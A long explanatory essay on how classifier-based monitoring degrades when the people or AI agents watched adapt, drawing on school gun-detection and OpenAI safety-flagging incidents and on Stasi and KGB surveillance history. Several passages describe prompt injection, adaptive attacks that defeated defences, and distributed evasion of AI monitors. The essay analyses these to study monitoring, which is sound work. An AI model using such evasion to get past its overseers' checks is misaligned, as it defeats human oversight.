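# How well AI monitoring of behaviour holds up when the people or AI agents watched adapt

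## What is behavioural monitoring by classifier, and what counts as evading it?

Behavioural monitoring is the continuous observation of what people or AI agents do, to find conduct the observer wants to stop. Police forces, employers, banks and examination boards long relied on people and paper records for this. Now a classifier often does the first sorting. A classifier is a rule or trained model that turns observations into a score or a label such as "suspicious". Banks run classifiers on payments, schools on camera footage, and AI companies on customers' conversations with their chatbots. Developers also run them on the work of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks largely on their own.

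People and some AI agents can change their behaviour when they know about a monitor, so a monitor that did well on last year's behaviour may do badly on this year's.

### One alert, from camera to police car

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. Software from Omnilert, a Virginia security company, was searching the school's camera footage for objects that resemble firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes the usual process. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a weapon. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the software flags the object, and Omnilert's monitoring staff review the flag. If they don't dismiss it, they send it to the school system, whose safety staff decide whether to call the police.

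That evening, according to a lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026, the software estimated a 90 percent probability of a gun. Omnilert's staff passed the alert on at 7:04 p.m. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed the images and cancelled the alert. But principals also receive these alerts, for awareness only, and at 7:17 Kenwood's principal reported this one to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. The lawsuit alleges that officers came with guns drawn, ordered the teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

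The classifier made the first mistake and the reviewers corrected it within two minutes, but the people who acted missed the correction. Maryland's inspector general for education later traced the flag to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand. According to The Banner, the inspector general also found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

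A camera may also fail to capture the object in a usable way. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. The complaint mentions camera placement, lighting and distance. No court has ruled on it.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the problem arose at a later stage, in the decision whether to tell the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar sequence for violent conduct, in which classifiers and other automated tools flag an account, trained reviewers assess it in context, and a limited number of cases are investigated further and may be referred to the police. In June 2025 this system flagged the account of the person who, according to the authorities, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British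 Columbia, in February 2026. Reviewers examined the account and the company banned it, but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. She added that OpenAI would now refer the same account because it has since revised its criteria.

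Even this account is in dispute. Lawsuits covered in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) allege that OpenAI's investigators did see a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but the company's public-relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. If the plaintiffs are right, detection and review both worked, and the only failure was the decision not to alert the police, which a better classifier would not have changed.

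### How to count the errors

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real, meaning that they involve the conduct the observer is looking for. (The figures are hypothetical.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent cases | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of real cases in the population watched, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, 80 in 100, or 80 percent. The other 20 are misses. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, 45 in 900, or 5 percent. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, 80 in 125, or 64 percent.

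The last two are easy to confuse. This monitor flags only 5 percent of innocent cases, yet 36 percent of its flags are wrong, and that share would be much higher with a base rate far below 10 percent, as in most real searches. The Kenwood students' lawsuit alleges that more than 99 percent of the district's alerts were false positives, which is a claim about the share of flags that are wrong, not about how often the software flags a harmless object. The inspector general's finding was narrower. According to Matthews, review at Omnilert filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged, and fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the school system over two years required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than 1 initial flag in 2,500 led to such a call. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved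 a second look, so the positive predictive value depends on what counts as real.

Nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity from those alert records alone, because a gun that the software never flags leaves no entry. The school system learns of such a miss only if something else reveals it.

The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a case, and changing it changes everything in the table except the base rate. With a higher threshold, the monitor might flag 60 real cases and 9 innocent ones, so sensitivity would fall to 60 percent, the false positive rate would fall to 1 percent, and the positive predictive value would rise to 87 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a miss and a false alarm each do, which these figures don't measure.

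Researchers who want to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold report ranking performance, or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. For example, 100 real and 900 innocent cases form 90,000 pairs, and if the real case scores higher in 81,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and ranking every real case above every innocent one gives 1.

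### Stopping, hiding and dividing

A monitor may deter people from doing what it looks for, and for many operators this deterrence is the main reason to have one. Others carry on but change how they behave so that the monitor doesn't flag them, which is adaptive evasion. In distributed evasion, several people, accounts or agents each do part of the activity so that no single part looks suspicious. Collusion is secret coordination between parties who are supposed to act independently or check one another.

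Deterrence and successful evasion look the same in the monitor's records, because both reduce the number of flags. A security department whose alerts fall by half after it installs a new system can't tell from the alerts whether the conduct has halved or the system is missing more of it. To find out, it needs a measure of the conduct that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as random audits, reports from victims or later testimony from the people monitored.

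Scoring each case more accurately may not help against distributed evasion, when each case really is innocuous on its own. The monitor has to connect the cases. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations does not. In computer security, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, discuss defences that keep a history of each user's queries to an AI model and look for sequences typical of an attack. They point out that several of these defences assume the defender can trace queries to identifiable actors who collaborate little or not at all. A later defence, Blacklight, compares queries without needing to know who sent them, but other researchers then found a way to evade it too.

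It is not always clear whether an act counts as evasion. After the ban, the Tumbler Ridge user had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat violators missed. The company discovered it only once the perpetrator's name was public. O'Leary discusses this under attempts to evade safeguards, but the user could equally have been trying to get the service back, with no thought of detection. In either case, the system failed to recognise that both accounts belonged to the same person.

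A monitor can also miss something without anyone evading it. If poor lighting hid the handgun in Nashville, the system could fail without anyone adapting to it. Innocent people adapt too. Allen now avoids the benches where the police stopped him, his grandfather told The Banner. When enough innocent people change their habits, the monitor's model of normal conduct goes out of date, along with its model of the conduct it is meant to detect.

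### Why a test on people who are not adapting does not settle the matter

Developers normally test a classifier on past cases for which they know the right answer. They expect the result to hold for future cases because they assume those cases come from the same distribution as the test set. The assumption fails once the people being watched respond to the classifier, because the classifier then influences the behaviour it scores.

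Suppose 40 of the 80 people the monitor catches in the table lower their scores to just below the threshold, and nobody else changes anything. Sensitivity drops from 80 percent to 40. The false positive rate stays at 5 percent because the innocent are behaving as before, but the same 45 innocent people now make up more than half of the 85 flags. The AUROC hardly moves, so a developer who watched only that number would conclude that little had happened. Each of the 40 has fallen below at most the 45 innocent cases that were over the threshold, so at most 1,800 of the 90,000 pairs change order, and the AUROC falls from 0.90 to no lower than 0.88.

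Machine learning experiments find gaps of this kind. *Prompt injection* is an attack that plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page, in the hope that the agent follows them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against attacks from fixed templates, which took no account of the defence, and against adaptive attacks, which an automated procedure revised after observing the outcomes. The defences that did best against the templates let few of those attacks through, but the adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the defences because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered a subset of 40 that the researchers had picked out as vulnerable. The 50 percent is therefore not an estimate for the whole set, but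 the results do show that a defence can have a low failure rate on the fixed test and a high one on the adaptive test.

Part of the explanation is that one side can adapt after the other has committed. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys techniques for protecting images by adding a faint signal before publication. The protector can't revise the signal after release, so its survival against opponents who don't know about it "says little" about its survival against those who do. A monitor's operator is in a somewhat better position because they can retrain the monitor or move its threshold, but only after noticing that something has changed.

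Adapting does not always succeed in evading detection. Efforts to avoid detection can leave traces of their own, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a defence that fully withstood the adaptive attack that had defeated Blacklight. They also showed that attackers who learn from a defence's responses can get past it if it stays fixed. A test without adaptation doesn't measure whether a monitor's performance will fall when those it watches adapt, or by how much.

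### What secret-police archives can add

Experiments like these last hours or days, and their opponents are mostly programs. Evidence on how whole populations adapt to monitoring over decades is much scarcer, because organisations that monitor people seldom open their files. The main exception is the secret police of the former Soviet bloc, especially the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. The Stasi Records Archive in Germany holds 111 kilometres of documents, and since 1992 more than 1.5 million people have gained access to their own files, which they can compare with what they remember doing. Almost nobody outside the organisation operating a modern classifier can make that comparison. These archives are therefore relevant to AI monitoring, because they are the fullest record of what near-total monitoring recorded and what it missed.

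The record is incomplete because some documents are torn and need to be reconstructed, and the files contain only what officers wrote down. Historians therefore have to use other sources to establish what the monitoring missed.

The larger difficulty is that the Stasi worked with paper. Its district office in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, left about 7 kilometres of documents and some 2.3 million index cards, according to the City of Chemnitz's *Federal Archives* page. At headquarters, officers relied on a motorised card-index cabinet, now in the DDR Museum in Berlin, to make the records usable at all. The museum warns that this did not make the files harmless, since the ministry regularly used them to persecute opponents. But searching and combining records was slow and costly, and the Stasi may have missed some things that were already in its files.

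That constraint lasted well into the computer age. The US National Security Agency, whose mass data collection Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, gathered more than the government could analyse in real time (Ball, 2026, *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*). Ball, a journalist who worked on those revelations, argues that language models have now removed this limit. If so, past failures caused by unread files are a poor guide to AI monitoring. Failures caused by people guarding what they said and did should be more relevant, because faster analysis can't find evidence that nobody produced.

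Unlike a classifier, an informer could ask questions, win someone's confidence and understand a joke, but could also lie, settle scores or leave a friend out of the report. A classifier can apply one rule to millions of people at once, but any weakness in it is present wherever it runs. By contrast, someone in East Germany who worked out which colleague was reporting on him had learned very little about the next informer.

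## What did the Stasi detect, and what did it miss?

In 1989 the Stasi, which spied both at home and abroad, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million people. It also had registered informers outside its regular staff, whom it called unofficial collaborators (IM, from *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter*). The usual count is about 189,000, of whom more than 170,000 worked for the branches that watched East Germany itself. The historian Jefferson Adams, writing in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (ed. Spiekermann, 2014), says that no other state security force in history was as large relative to the population. Yet the Stasi neither predicted nor stopped the mass protests that brought down the government that autumn.

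### How many informers were there?

In 2008 the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised the estimate of Stasi informers in 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). In 2013 Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian at the agency that kept the Stasi's files, argued for 109,000. Both totals rest on the Stasi's own statistics for the end of 1988, so the gap comes mostly from whom each historian counts as an informer. The German government listed the disputed categories in its answer to parliament, *Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter des Ministeriums für Staatssicherheit* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013).

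| Category | Number at the end of 1988 |
|---|---|
| Informers in the narrow sense | 109,281 |
| People registered as providing flats, cover addresses or telephones | about 30,000 |
| "Societal collaborators for security", mostly loyal citizens in responsible jobs | about 33,000 |
| Informers of the foreign intelligence branch | about 15,000 |

The first three rows add up to about 172,000. The government could not rule out that these rows already include the foreign intelligence informers, in which case the higher total counts some people twice.

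Kowalczuk would leave out the two middle rows. He pointed out that Stasi officers had often rented the flats themselves under a cover story, so no informer was involved, and that many of the societal collaborators dealt with the ministry much as any official would. BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014) tested this on a sample of files. Of 502 usable files on flats and similar services, 245 involved no recruited civilian. Those 245 are weak support for Kowalczuk, because the ministry had relabelled most such files in 1983 and 1984, so they probably never entered the 1988 count of informers. The researchers also suspected that officers had destroyed more of the files on real people in the autumn of 1989, which would distort the sample. Even so, only 71 of the 257 files on recruited civilians contained any reports from them.

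The societal collaborators were harder to classify. Among all 144 in the county of Nordhausen, 51 reported only on matters related to their jobs, 43 also reported on people they knew privately, and 13 had files containing no reports. BStU kept both categories in the total but warned that the statistics count files. Many informer files lay untouched for long periods, so fewer than 189,000 people were informing at any one time, and nobody knows how many fewer. The total also leaves out neighbours who denounced someone once without being asked, and managers who answered the ministry's questions as part of their work.

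People under surveillance were affected less by the true number of informants than by the number they believed there were. Richard Popplewell, a historian of the Stasi, spent the summer of 1989 at a university in Czechoslovakia, where students generally believed that one in five of them worked for the secret police. He remarks in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (Popplewell, 1992) that the fear restricted discussion just as much whether or not the figure was correct.

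### What the network found

Late in 1988 the ministry's leaders told every district office to report on the opposition groups in its area. The summary of 1 June 1989, available in English as German History in Documents and Images' *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (1989), counted about 160 groups, almost all of which met within the Protestant churches. They had about 2,500 members, including people on the fringes, so the ministry had some 36 full-time employees for each member. About 600 members had leading roles, and about 60 formed what the analysts called the "hard core". The summary named eleven of the 60, including the painter Bärbel Bohley and the pastor Rainer Eppelmann, who both helped to found new political organisations that autumn.

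Archivists writing for the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's website of original documents, think these counts are probably more accurate than the interpretation that came with them. The ministry seems to have detected a large share of organised opposition groups, though its own count leaves out any it missed.

The ministry also had informers inside the opposition. Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who defended dissidents, became chairman of Democratic Awakening, one of the new parties of 1989. Ibrahim Böhme led the refounded Social Democrats. Both men had informed for the Stasi for years, and both stepped down when this came out around the time of the free election of March 1990.

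The ministry knew who the activists were but could not stop them from organising. By the 1980s the government wanted Western credit and a good reputation abroad, so it often avoided imprisoning well-known critics. The ministry instead used what it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers spread rumours about a person, arranged failures at work, and made members of a group suspect one another. The June summary acknowledged that efforts to reduce the number of groups had failed, because new ones formed as fast as old ones dissolved. In 1988 alone, activists founded eight peace circles and eight ecological groups.

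The ministry and the other organs of repression did much better against strikes. Jens Gieseke, another historian in Spiekermann's collection, cites research by Renate Hürtgen on how strikes, walkouts and collective petitions fell almost to nothing in the 1970s and 1980s under the constant threat of prosecution. Workers can't usefully strike in secret, so the decline probably reflects real deterrence rather than just strikes the ministry missed. The ministry's main police work was catching people who wanted to leave the country. From 1961 onwards, about 70 to 80 percent of all arrest cases involved people who had tried to leave in some way.

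In the 1960s, the Stasi spent years trying to find out who had written "hostile" graffiti in the northern village of Dabel, including some on the wall of the local policeman's house. The officers were convinced that the villagers knew, but they never got anyone to tell them. The historian Jan Palmowski has since identified 46 informers among the villagers, which suggests that an informer could report regularly and still keep quiet about a neighbour.

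The informers were also in the wrong places for finding opponents. Although the ministry's guidelines called for penetrating hostile circles, most informers were members of the ruling party, and many were officials, soldiers or police. Gieseke takes this as evidence that much of the Stasi's work was keeping the state's own upper ranks in line. The ministry therefore heard most from people whose careers depended on appearing loyal. Nearly all the opposition groups met in the churches. The ministry had placed one of its own officers in the church administration in Magdeburg and recruited some senior churchmen, but according to the Stasi-Mediathek it never managed to infiltrate the churches as a whole.

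### From the informer to the party leadership

An informer usually met an officer in a safe flat, and the officer wrote up or collected the report. Gieseke explains that officers tended to exaggerate the number of meetings and the quality of what they had learned, because they had recruitment targets to meet and wanted to look successful. They also misrepresented why people had agreed to inform. "Political conviction" was a more respectable reason than fear, so officers entered it on an extremely high share of the forms.

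The reports then went to analysts in the county office, who passed them to the responsible department or filed them. County offices compiled summaries for the district office, which condensed them again for headquarters in Berlin. A former member of the central analysis group, whom Popplewell quotes, said that because of this second condensing "we were no longer receiving the original information." The title of his published recollections describes the reporting line as a one-way street.

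The ministry also deliberately filtered what it told the party. Walter Süß, a longtime researcher at the records agency, describes this in Spiekermann's collection. District offices sent local party leaders written reports, often daily, on everything from the mood in factories to shortages in the shops, and the head of the office briefed the local party secretary in person once a week. But officers were not allowed to tell the party about their informers or methods, and they had to edit each report so that the reader couldn't recognise anyone then under investigation. A party secretary who read that workers at a plant were angry couldn't find out whether this came from one person with a grudge or from twenty people in different workshops.

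Erich Mielke, minister from 1957 to 1989, dealt with most security matters alone with the party leader, Erich Honecker, after the Tuesday meetings of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. No records of these conversations survive. Süß concludes that the party made the decisions, but that the Stasi could influence them by choosing what to pass on, and that the party had little means of checking.

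### Index cards and computers

In *Vom Scheitern der kybernetischen Utopie* ("On the failure of the cybernetic utopia"), Christian Booß (2021) studies what the ministry did with all this material, beginning with the county office in Gransee, north of Berlin, which was responsible for 43,495 residents. The office had posts for 38 staff, 16 of whom ran informers. In 1988 its 120 informers supplied 1,068 items that the office considered relevant, about nine each. Its main card index held some 22,500 names, equivalent to about half the county's population, although some of the cards were for people who lived elsewhere.

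Most of the office's growth went into routine checks. Officers made enquiries about 737 people in 1986, 1,003 in 1987 and 1,170 in 1988, mainly because someone had applied to travel to the West or needed a security clearance. An officer from another county later complained that they'd had to look into "every granny" who wanted to go to the West. Serious investigations did not grow in the same way. The office was supposed to open six full cases against suspects in 1988 but opened only one, because the rest of its material was too thin. Booß cautions that the low number could mean either that the office was bad at finding opponents or that it had stepped in early enough to stop their plans. Its officers naturally preferred the second explanation.

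The ministry had hoped to do better than this through cybernetics, the science of steering systems by feedback, which became fashionable in the Soviet bloc in the 1960s. A new generation of analysts believed that with enough good information from below, the leadership could steer the secret police, and socialism with it, by correcting errors as they appeared. Their early tool was the edge-notched card. Each hole along the card's rim stood for a characteristic, and a clerk clipped open the holes that applied to the person. When a clerk pushed a needle through one hole in a stack and lifted, the cards clipped at that hole dropped out. This was a quick way to search for any characteristic that had a hole, but if the ministry later became interested in one it had not thought of when it designed the card, a clerk had to go back to the files.

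Computers came late, and by the 1980s the ministry had a central electronic database of persons. The historian Briana Smith, who reviewed the book, lists the reasons Booß gives for its disappointing performance:

- The machines had limited storage, and new information took a long time to reach them.
- Staff failed to carry over material from the older card systems, and regional units did not share their data.
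- The search categories were too rigid to follow changing times.
- Mielke distrusted electronic records and insisted on a paper copy of everything, so the computers did little to reduce the flood of paper.

Demands on the system also kept growing, because far more Westerners came to visit after East and West Germany normalised their relations in the early 1970s, and having one in your home was enough to put you in the card index. Booß therefore proposes replacing the common image of blanket surveillance with that of a dragnet, which searched the population mainly for Western contacts. He also warns that the ministry now looks more old-fashioned than it was, because many of its electronic storage media were destroyed at the end and mostly paper records survive.

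A modern system could avoid most of these faults, but better technology would not fix two of them. Regional offices could still guard their data, and a dragnet for Western contacts would have run faster on better computers but still looked only for those contacts.

### Why was the ministry not ready for 1989?

On 31 August 1989 Mielke asked his district chiefs whether another 17 June, an uprising like the one in 1953, was about to break out. The chief from Gera said it would not, because they were there to prevent one. The historians Armin Mitter and Stefan Wolle published a transcript of the exchange in 1990. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them pass. Honecker lost power the following week, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

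Popplewell blames "ideological blinkers" that the ministry shared with the party. Since the late 1950s, official doctrine had classed dissent as enemy subversion, which would lead an analyst to look for an enemy behind any dissent. The June summary attributes the opposition groups to Western governments, diplomats and journalists, and names the West German correspondents it holds responsible. It describes the groups as under the control of state and society. On 19 September, as new opposition organisations were forming, the analysts recommended setting up a working group to prepare better arguments for the party. Even during the revolution, Popplewell writes, they believed a vigorous presentation of party policy could cure the discontent.

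The blinkers seem to have affected how the analysts interpreted their information more than the information itself. Their reports on the public mood in the 1970s, which Gieseke has studied, recorded how much people minded the travel ban and the lack of democratic elections. One former officer recalled that the ministry had been reporting shortages for years. On 9 September 1989 it produced a paper on why people were leaving the country, which listed poor supplies, restrictions on travel and overbearing officials, much as a Western newspaper might have done. So the leadership had access to an account of what was wrong, but it lacked a good reason to think that the population would act in October after not doing so for 28 years.

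Booß argues that the Stasi was overloaded, because the more a service collects, the harder it becomes to find and recognise the information that matters. He also argues that the fixation on Western contacts took resources away from watching the opposition. This is a persuasive account of the ministry's inefficiency but a less persuasive explanation of 1989, because the ministry had found and counted the organised opposition. Overload would explain the failure only if a quicker analyst could have predicted the crowds from some overlooked file, and it's hard to say what such a file would have contained, since most of the people who marched in Leipzig had not been planning to.

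The economist Timur Kuran built his explanation around that fact in *Now Out of Never* (1991). He starts from preference falsification, his term for misstating one's views in public because honesty is risky. For someone who privately dislikes the government, opposing it openly brings the relief of being honest but also a risk of punishment, which shrinks as more people join in. Each person therefore has a threshold, the percentage of the population that must already be in open opposition before they will join. Thresholds range from 0, for someone who will protest alone, to 100, for someone who will never protest.

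Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people. The first two rows of the table are his, and the third is a variation on them.

| | Thresholds of the ten people, in percent | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| The second person's threshold falls to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |
| Six other people's thresholds fall to 20 instead | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 1 |

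At the starting point, one person in ten protests. Everyone else would join only if more than 10 percent were already protesting, so nobody follows. In the second row, one person has become slightly bolder, perhaps after a bad day with an official, and will now join at 10 percent. That brings the protest to 20 percent, which is enough for a third person to join, and so on until nine of the ten are in the street. In the third row, six people have become bolder, most of them by much more than the person in the second row, but still only one person protests.

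A secret police force would have found one opponent in the first row, one in the third, and one at the start of the second, shortly before the government fell. An accurate count of opponents would not have helped it foresee the fall. Neither would a good survey of the general mood, since the mood changed most in the row where nothing happened. The June summary's figure of 2,500 has a similar limitation. It leaves out sympathisers and the "politically misled", people who turned up to support the groups without belonging to them, and on Kuran's account those were the people to worry about.

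East Germans grumbled quite openly about wages, prices and shortages. According to Gieseke, workers mostly went unpunished for this because the Stasi classed such talk as "politically unclear" rather than hostile. People were more careful about the party's right to rule and other forbidden subjects, but the mood reports picked up a good deal even there. It therefore goes too far to say that a whole population fooled the police about its opinions, as a simple account of preference falsification would. Many people could not have stated their own threshold for joining a protest, because they had never been in a position to find out, so informers could hardly have learned it from them. Kuran cites a survey from early 1990 that asked East Germans whether they had expected such a peaceful revolution a year before. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so quickly, and 76 percent said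 it had taken them completely by surprise.

The model has a weakness as a historical explanation, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance and a historian can later choose ones that fit almost any outcome. Kuran accepts this limit and expects revolutions to keep surprising people. The model does explain why the surprise in 1989 was so widespread. Dissidents, the West German government and foreign scholars were surprised too, although they did not share the Stasi's ideology or its filing problems.

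None of this explains why the ministry failed to clear the streets once the crowds were there. It had the means, and in early October it was still working with the police to break up demonstrations, beating large numbers of people and detaining thousands to protect the celebrations of the country's fortieth anniversary. Süß argues that its generals no longer believed force alone would end the crisis and were waiting for the party to offer a political solution. The new leader, Egon Krenz, renounced force and promised dialogue, but had little else to offer. In mid-October Mielke told his staff that all their measures must conform to the party's line. *The Stasi and the Peaceful Revolution of the German Democratic Republic*, a study based on the ministry's archives, similarly concludes that violence remained a serious option until the autumn, when the members of the Politburo no longer thought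 it legitimate, and that the Stasi was powerless without their order.

Some of the evidence for this comes from former officers, who have an interest in saying that they knew everything and that the politicians let them down. Popplewell notes that they were biased and hated Krenz. But the ministry's obedience was on record before anyone needed an excuse, and refusal to act explains the failure to stop the protests better than a shortage of information does. That refusal also matters in Kuran's model, because once the security forces had let one large march go by, joining the next became less risky, which lowered many people's thresholds for joining at once.

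### What the surveillance left behind

The ministry dissolved within months. Some East Germans later learned from their files that a friend or colleague had been reporting on them for years.

In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch tried to measure the lasting damage by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Such counties are likely to be similar in most ways, but they fell under different Stasi district offices, some of which recruited informers more heavily than others. Simply comparing counties with many informers to counties with few would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited most heavily where people already distrusted the state or where the local economy was in trouble.

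A particular county might still have had more informers for some local reason, such as an unruly factory. To deal with this, they added an instrumental variable, a quantity that shifts the number of informers in a county but should not affect trust or income there by any other route. They used the density of informers in the other counties of the same district, because it reflects how keen the district chief was to recruit but isn't affected by an unruly factory in the county itself.

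They found that a higher density of informers led to lower trust in other people and in institutions, and that the difference persisted long after reunification. It also led to lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. The result assumes that the district offices did not differ in some other way that mattered just as much at the border. East Germany abolished its districts in 1990, which rules out many later causes, though some old district borders are now borders between federal states with their own policies.

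## How did people in the Soviet Union and Poland adapt to being watched?

The KGB, the Soviet security service, often let people know they were being watched, whereas most East Germans under surveillance could only guess. From the late 1950s, KGB officers called in citizens who had attracted attention, told them what they had done wrong and warned them to stop. The KGB called this *profilaktika*, or prevention. Its central archive in Moscow is closed, so the detailed evidence comes mainly from the Baltic republics, especially Lithuania.

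### The KGB's preventive warnings

On 18 October 1978 Algirdas Aulas, a 34-year-old section head at a design bureau for radio electronics, came to the KGB building in Vilnius for an interview. An informer had reported him for telling anti-Soviet jokes and praising the American way of life. The economic historian Mark Harrison tells the story from the KGB's file in *You Have Been Warned* (2010). Before the interview, officers had other informers check the report, then collected formal statements from colleagues to protect the informers' identity. Aulas first denied it. When the officers set out the details, he admitted to the jokes, said he had only wanted to keep his staff entertained, and promised to change. His interviewers recommended no further surveillance, but their superior ordered a year of it.

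In *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour* (2015), Harrison compares the KGB's procedure to medical triage. Officers ignored people who behaved well, warned first-time offenders who still claimed to be loyal, and punished those who rejected the Soviet order or offended again. Much of the conduct that led to a warning was not obviously political. In some years the largest group warned was young women who met foreign sailors at the port of Klaipėda.

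In October 1975 the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the party's Central Committee figures for the whole Soviet Union. Between 1967 and 1974 his officers had warned 121,406 people, and courts had later tried 150 of them, about one in 800. Harrison notes that nobody can audit these figures, but says that even a rate 50 times higher would be far below reoffending rates in Western penal systems. That comparison makes the KGB's warnings look more effective than they were, because Western prisons hold people convicted of crimes. Many of those the KGB warned had told a joke or talked to a sailor, and would probably never have come before a court even without a warning.

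A trial is also a poor measure of whether someone went back to their old habits. Someone who carried on telling jokes, but only to his brother, would be counted as having stopped. The Lithuanian KGB's record of second warnings is a somewhat better measure. Of the 885 people it interviewed over 18 months from January 1973, it warned nine again. That count still leaves out anyone who repeated the offence without the KGB noticing.

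Andropov partly credited the warnings for a fall in prosecutions for state crimes, from 5,413 in 1959–62 to 2,423 in 1971–74. But the KGB had considerable influence over both numbers. *If You Do Not Change Your Behavior* (Nazrullaeva and Harrison, 2024) describes a Supreme Court review of June 1958, which found that too many prosecutions lacked evidence of counter-revolutionary intent. A new KGB chief who favoured milder methods took over that December. So the authorities may have been prosecuting a smaller share of the crimes they found.

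Harrison thinks the KGB's warnings changed people's behaviour through fear, and sees no reason to think that many people changed their minds. Within minutes, the person being warned learned that the KGB knew about their private life, which meant that somebody close to them had talked. The KGB warned only about 119 Lithuanians per million each year, roughly twice the Soviet average. Any large effect on society therefore had to come through the people around them, who noticed that a colleague no longer complained or joked. The KGB wanted this effect, but it must also have left informers with less to report.

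The KGB also came to depend more on what people said and did. Nazrullaeva and Harrison studied reports on 790 people whom officers warned in the late 1950s and the 1970s. In the earlier period many were known risks, such as Catholic priests, former partisans and people returning from the camps. By the 1970s a larger share had nothing suspicious in their background, and officers picked them out for their behaviour. This kind of monitoring is easier to defeat than background checks, because people can be careful about what they say but can't change their past.

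In May 1972 a student, Romas Kalanta, burned himself to death in the Lithuanian city of Kaunas. Over the following days between 3,000 and 3,500 people joined demonstrations, equivalent to about one in twelve of the city's 15- to 24-year-olds. A quarter of those detained belonged to the Communist youth league. The KGB's warnings were supposed to prevent this kind of outbreak, yet it responded by issuing more. The authorities imprisoned eight people and formally punished about 40, mostly with 10 to 15 days in police cells. They sent most of the other detainees for warnings. Colleges also quietly expelled many students.

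Lithuania then stayed fairly quiet until 1988, when a mass opposition appeared that led to independence two years later. The KGB issued 15,000 to 16,000 warnings a year across the Soviet Union until 1985, but only a few hundred a year by 1989. The timing fits Harrison's view that the warnings kept people quiet only while they feared the consequences of speaking. It's weak evidence by itself, because the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was loosening many other controls in the same years.

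### A newsletter the KGB could not keep closed

Warnings were meant for people who might still be deterred, but committed dissidents had already accepted the risk. Some of them produced samizdat, uncensored writing that readers copied on their own typewriters and passed on by hand. The best-known samizdat periodical in Russian was the *Chronicle of Current Events*, a dry record of searches, trials and conditions in the camps.

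The KGB soon found out who was behind the *Chronicle*, whose first issue is dated 30 April 1968. In a memorandum of 11 June, *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1968), Andropov named Pavel Litvinov, Natalya Gorbanevskaya and Pyotr Yakir among those who had prepared the issue and were distributing it. Gorbanevskaya had compiled and typed it. Officers arrested her in December 1969 while she was working on number 11, which came out on time and reported her arrest. Others took over as editors. By late 1972, Time magazine noted, 27 issues had appeared regularly despite frequent efforts to stop them.

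The KGB did interrupt the *Chronicle* by threatening to make arrests for every new issue. In January 1972 it began searches and arrests in several cities as part of "Case 24", and that summer it arrested Yakir, who began to cooperate. On 4 November it let his daughter visit him in prison, with two investigators in the room. According to the *Chronicle*'s own report, *Case 24 (part one)* (1972), Yakir told her that every new issue would lengthen his sentence and lead to new arrests. The investigators confirmed that there would be arrests and added that those arrested would not necessarily be the people who had made the issue.

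This required much less accurate detection by the KGB than finding the editors did. A police force willing to punish the wrong suspects can tolerate many false positives, as long as the people it wants to influence care about those suspects. The editors cared, and stopped after issue 27. In January 1973 the KGB still arrested a woman who had sometimes helped with the typing.

The next three issues circulated only in May 1974, after a gap of about a year and a half. In a note *To readers of the “Chronicle”*, dated December 1972, the editors wrote that silence would have helped, if only passively, a "tactic of hostages". They also gave up some of their secrecy. Sergei Kovalev, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich handed the new issues to foreign journalists and signed a statement taking responsibility for distributing them. They hoped this would make it harder for the KGB to blame anyone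 else.

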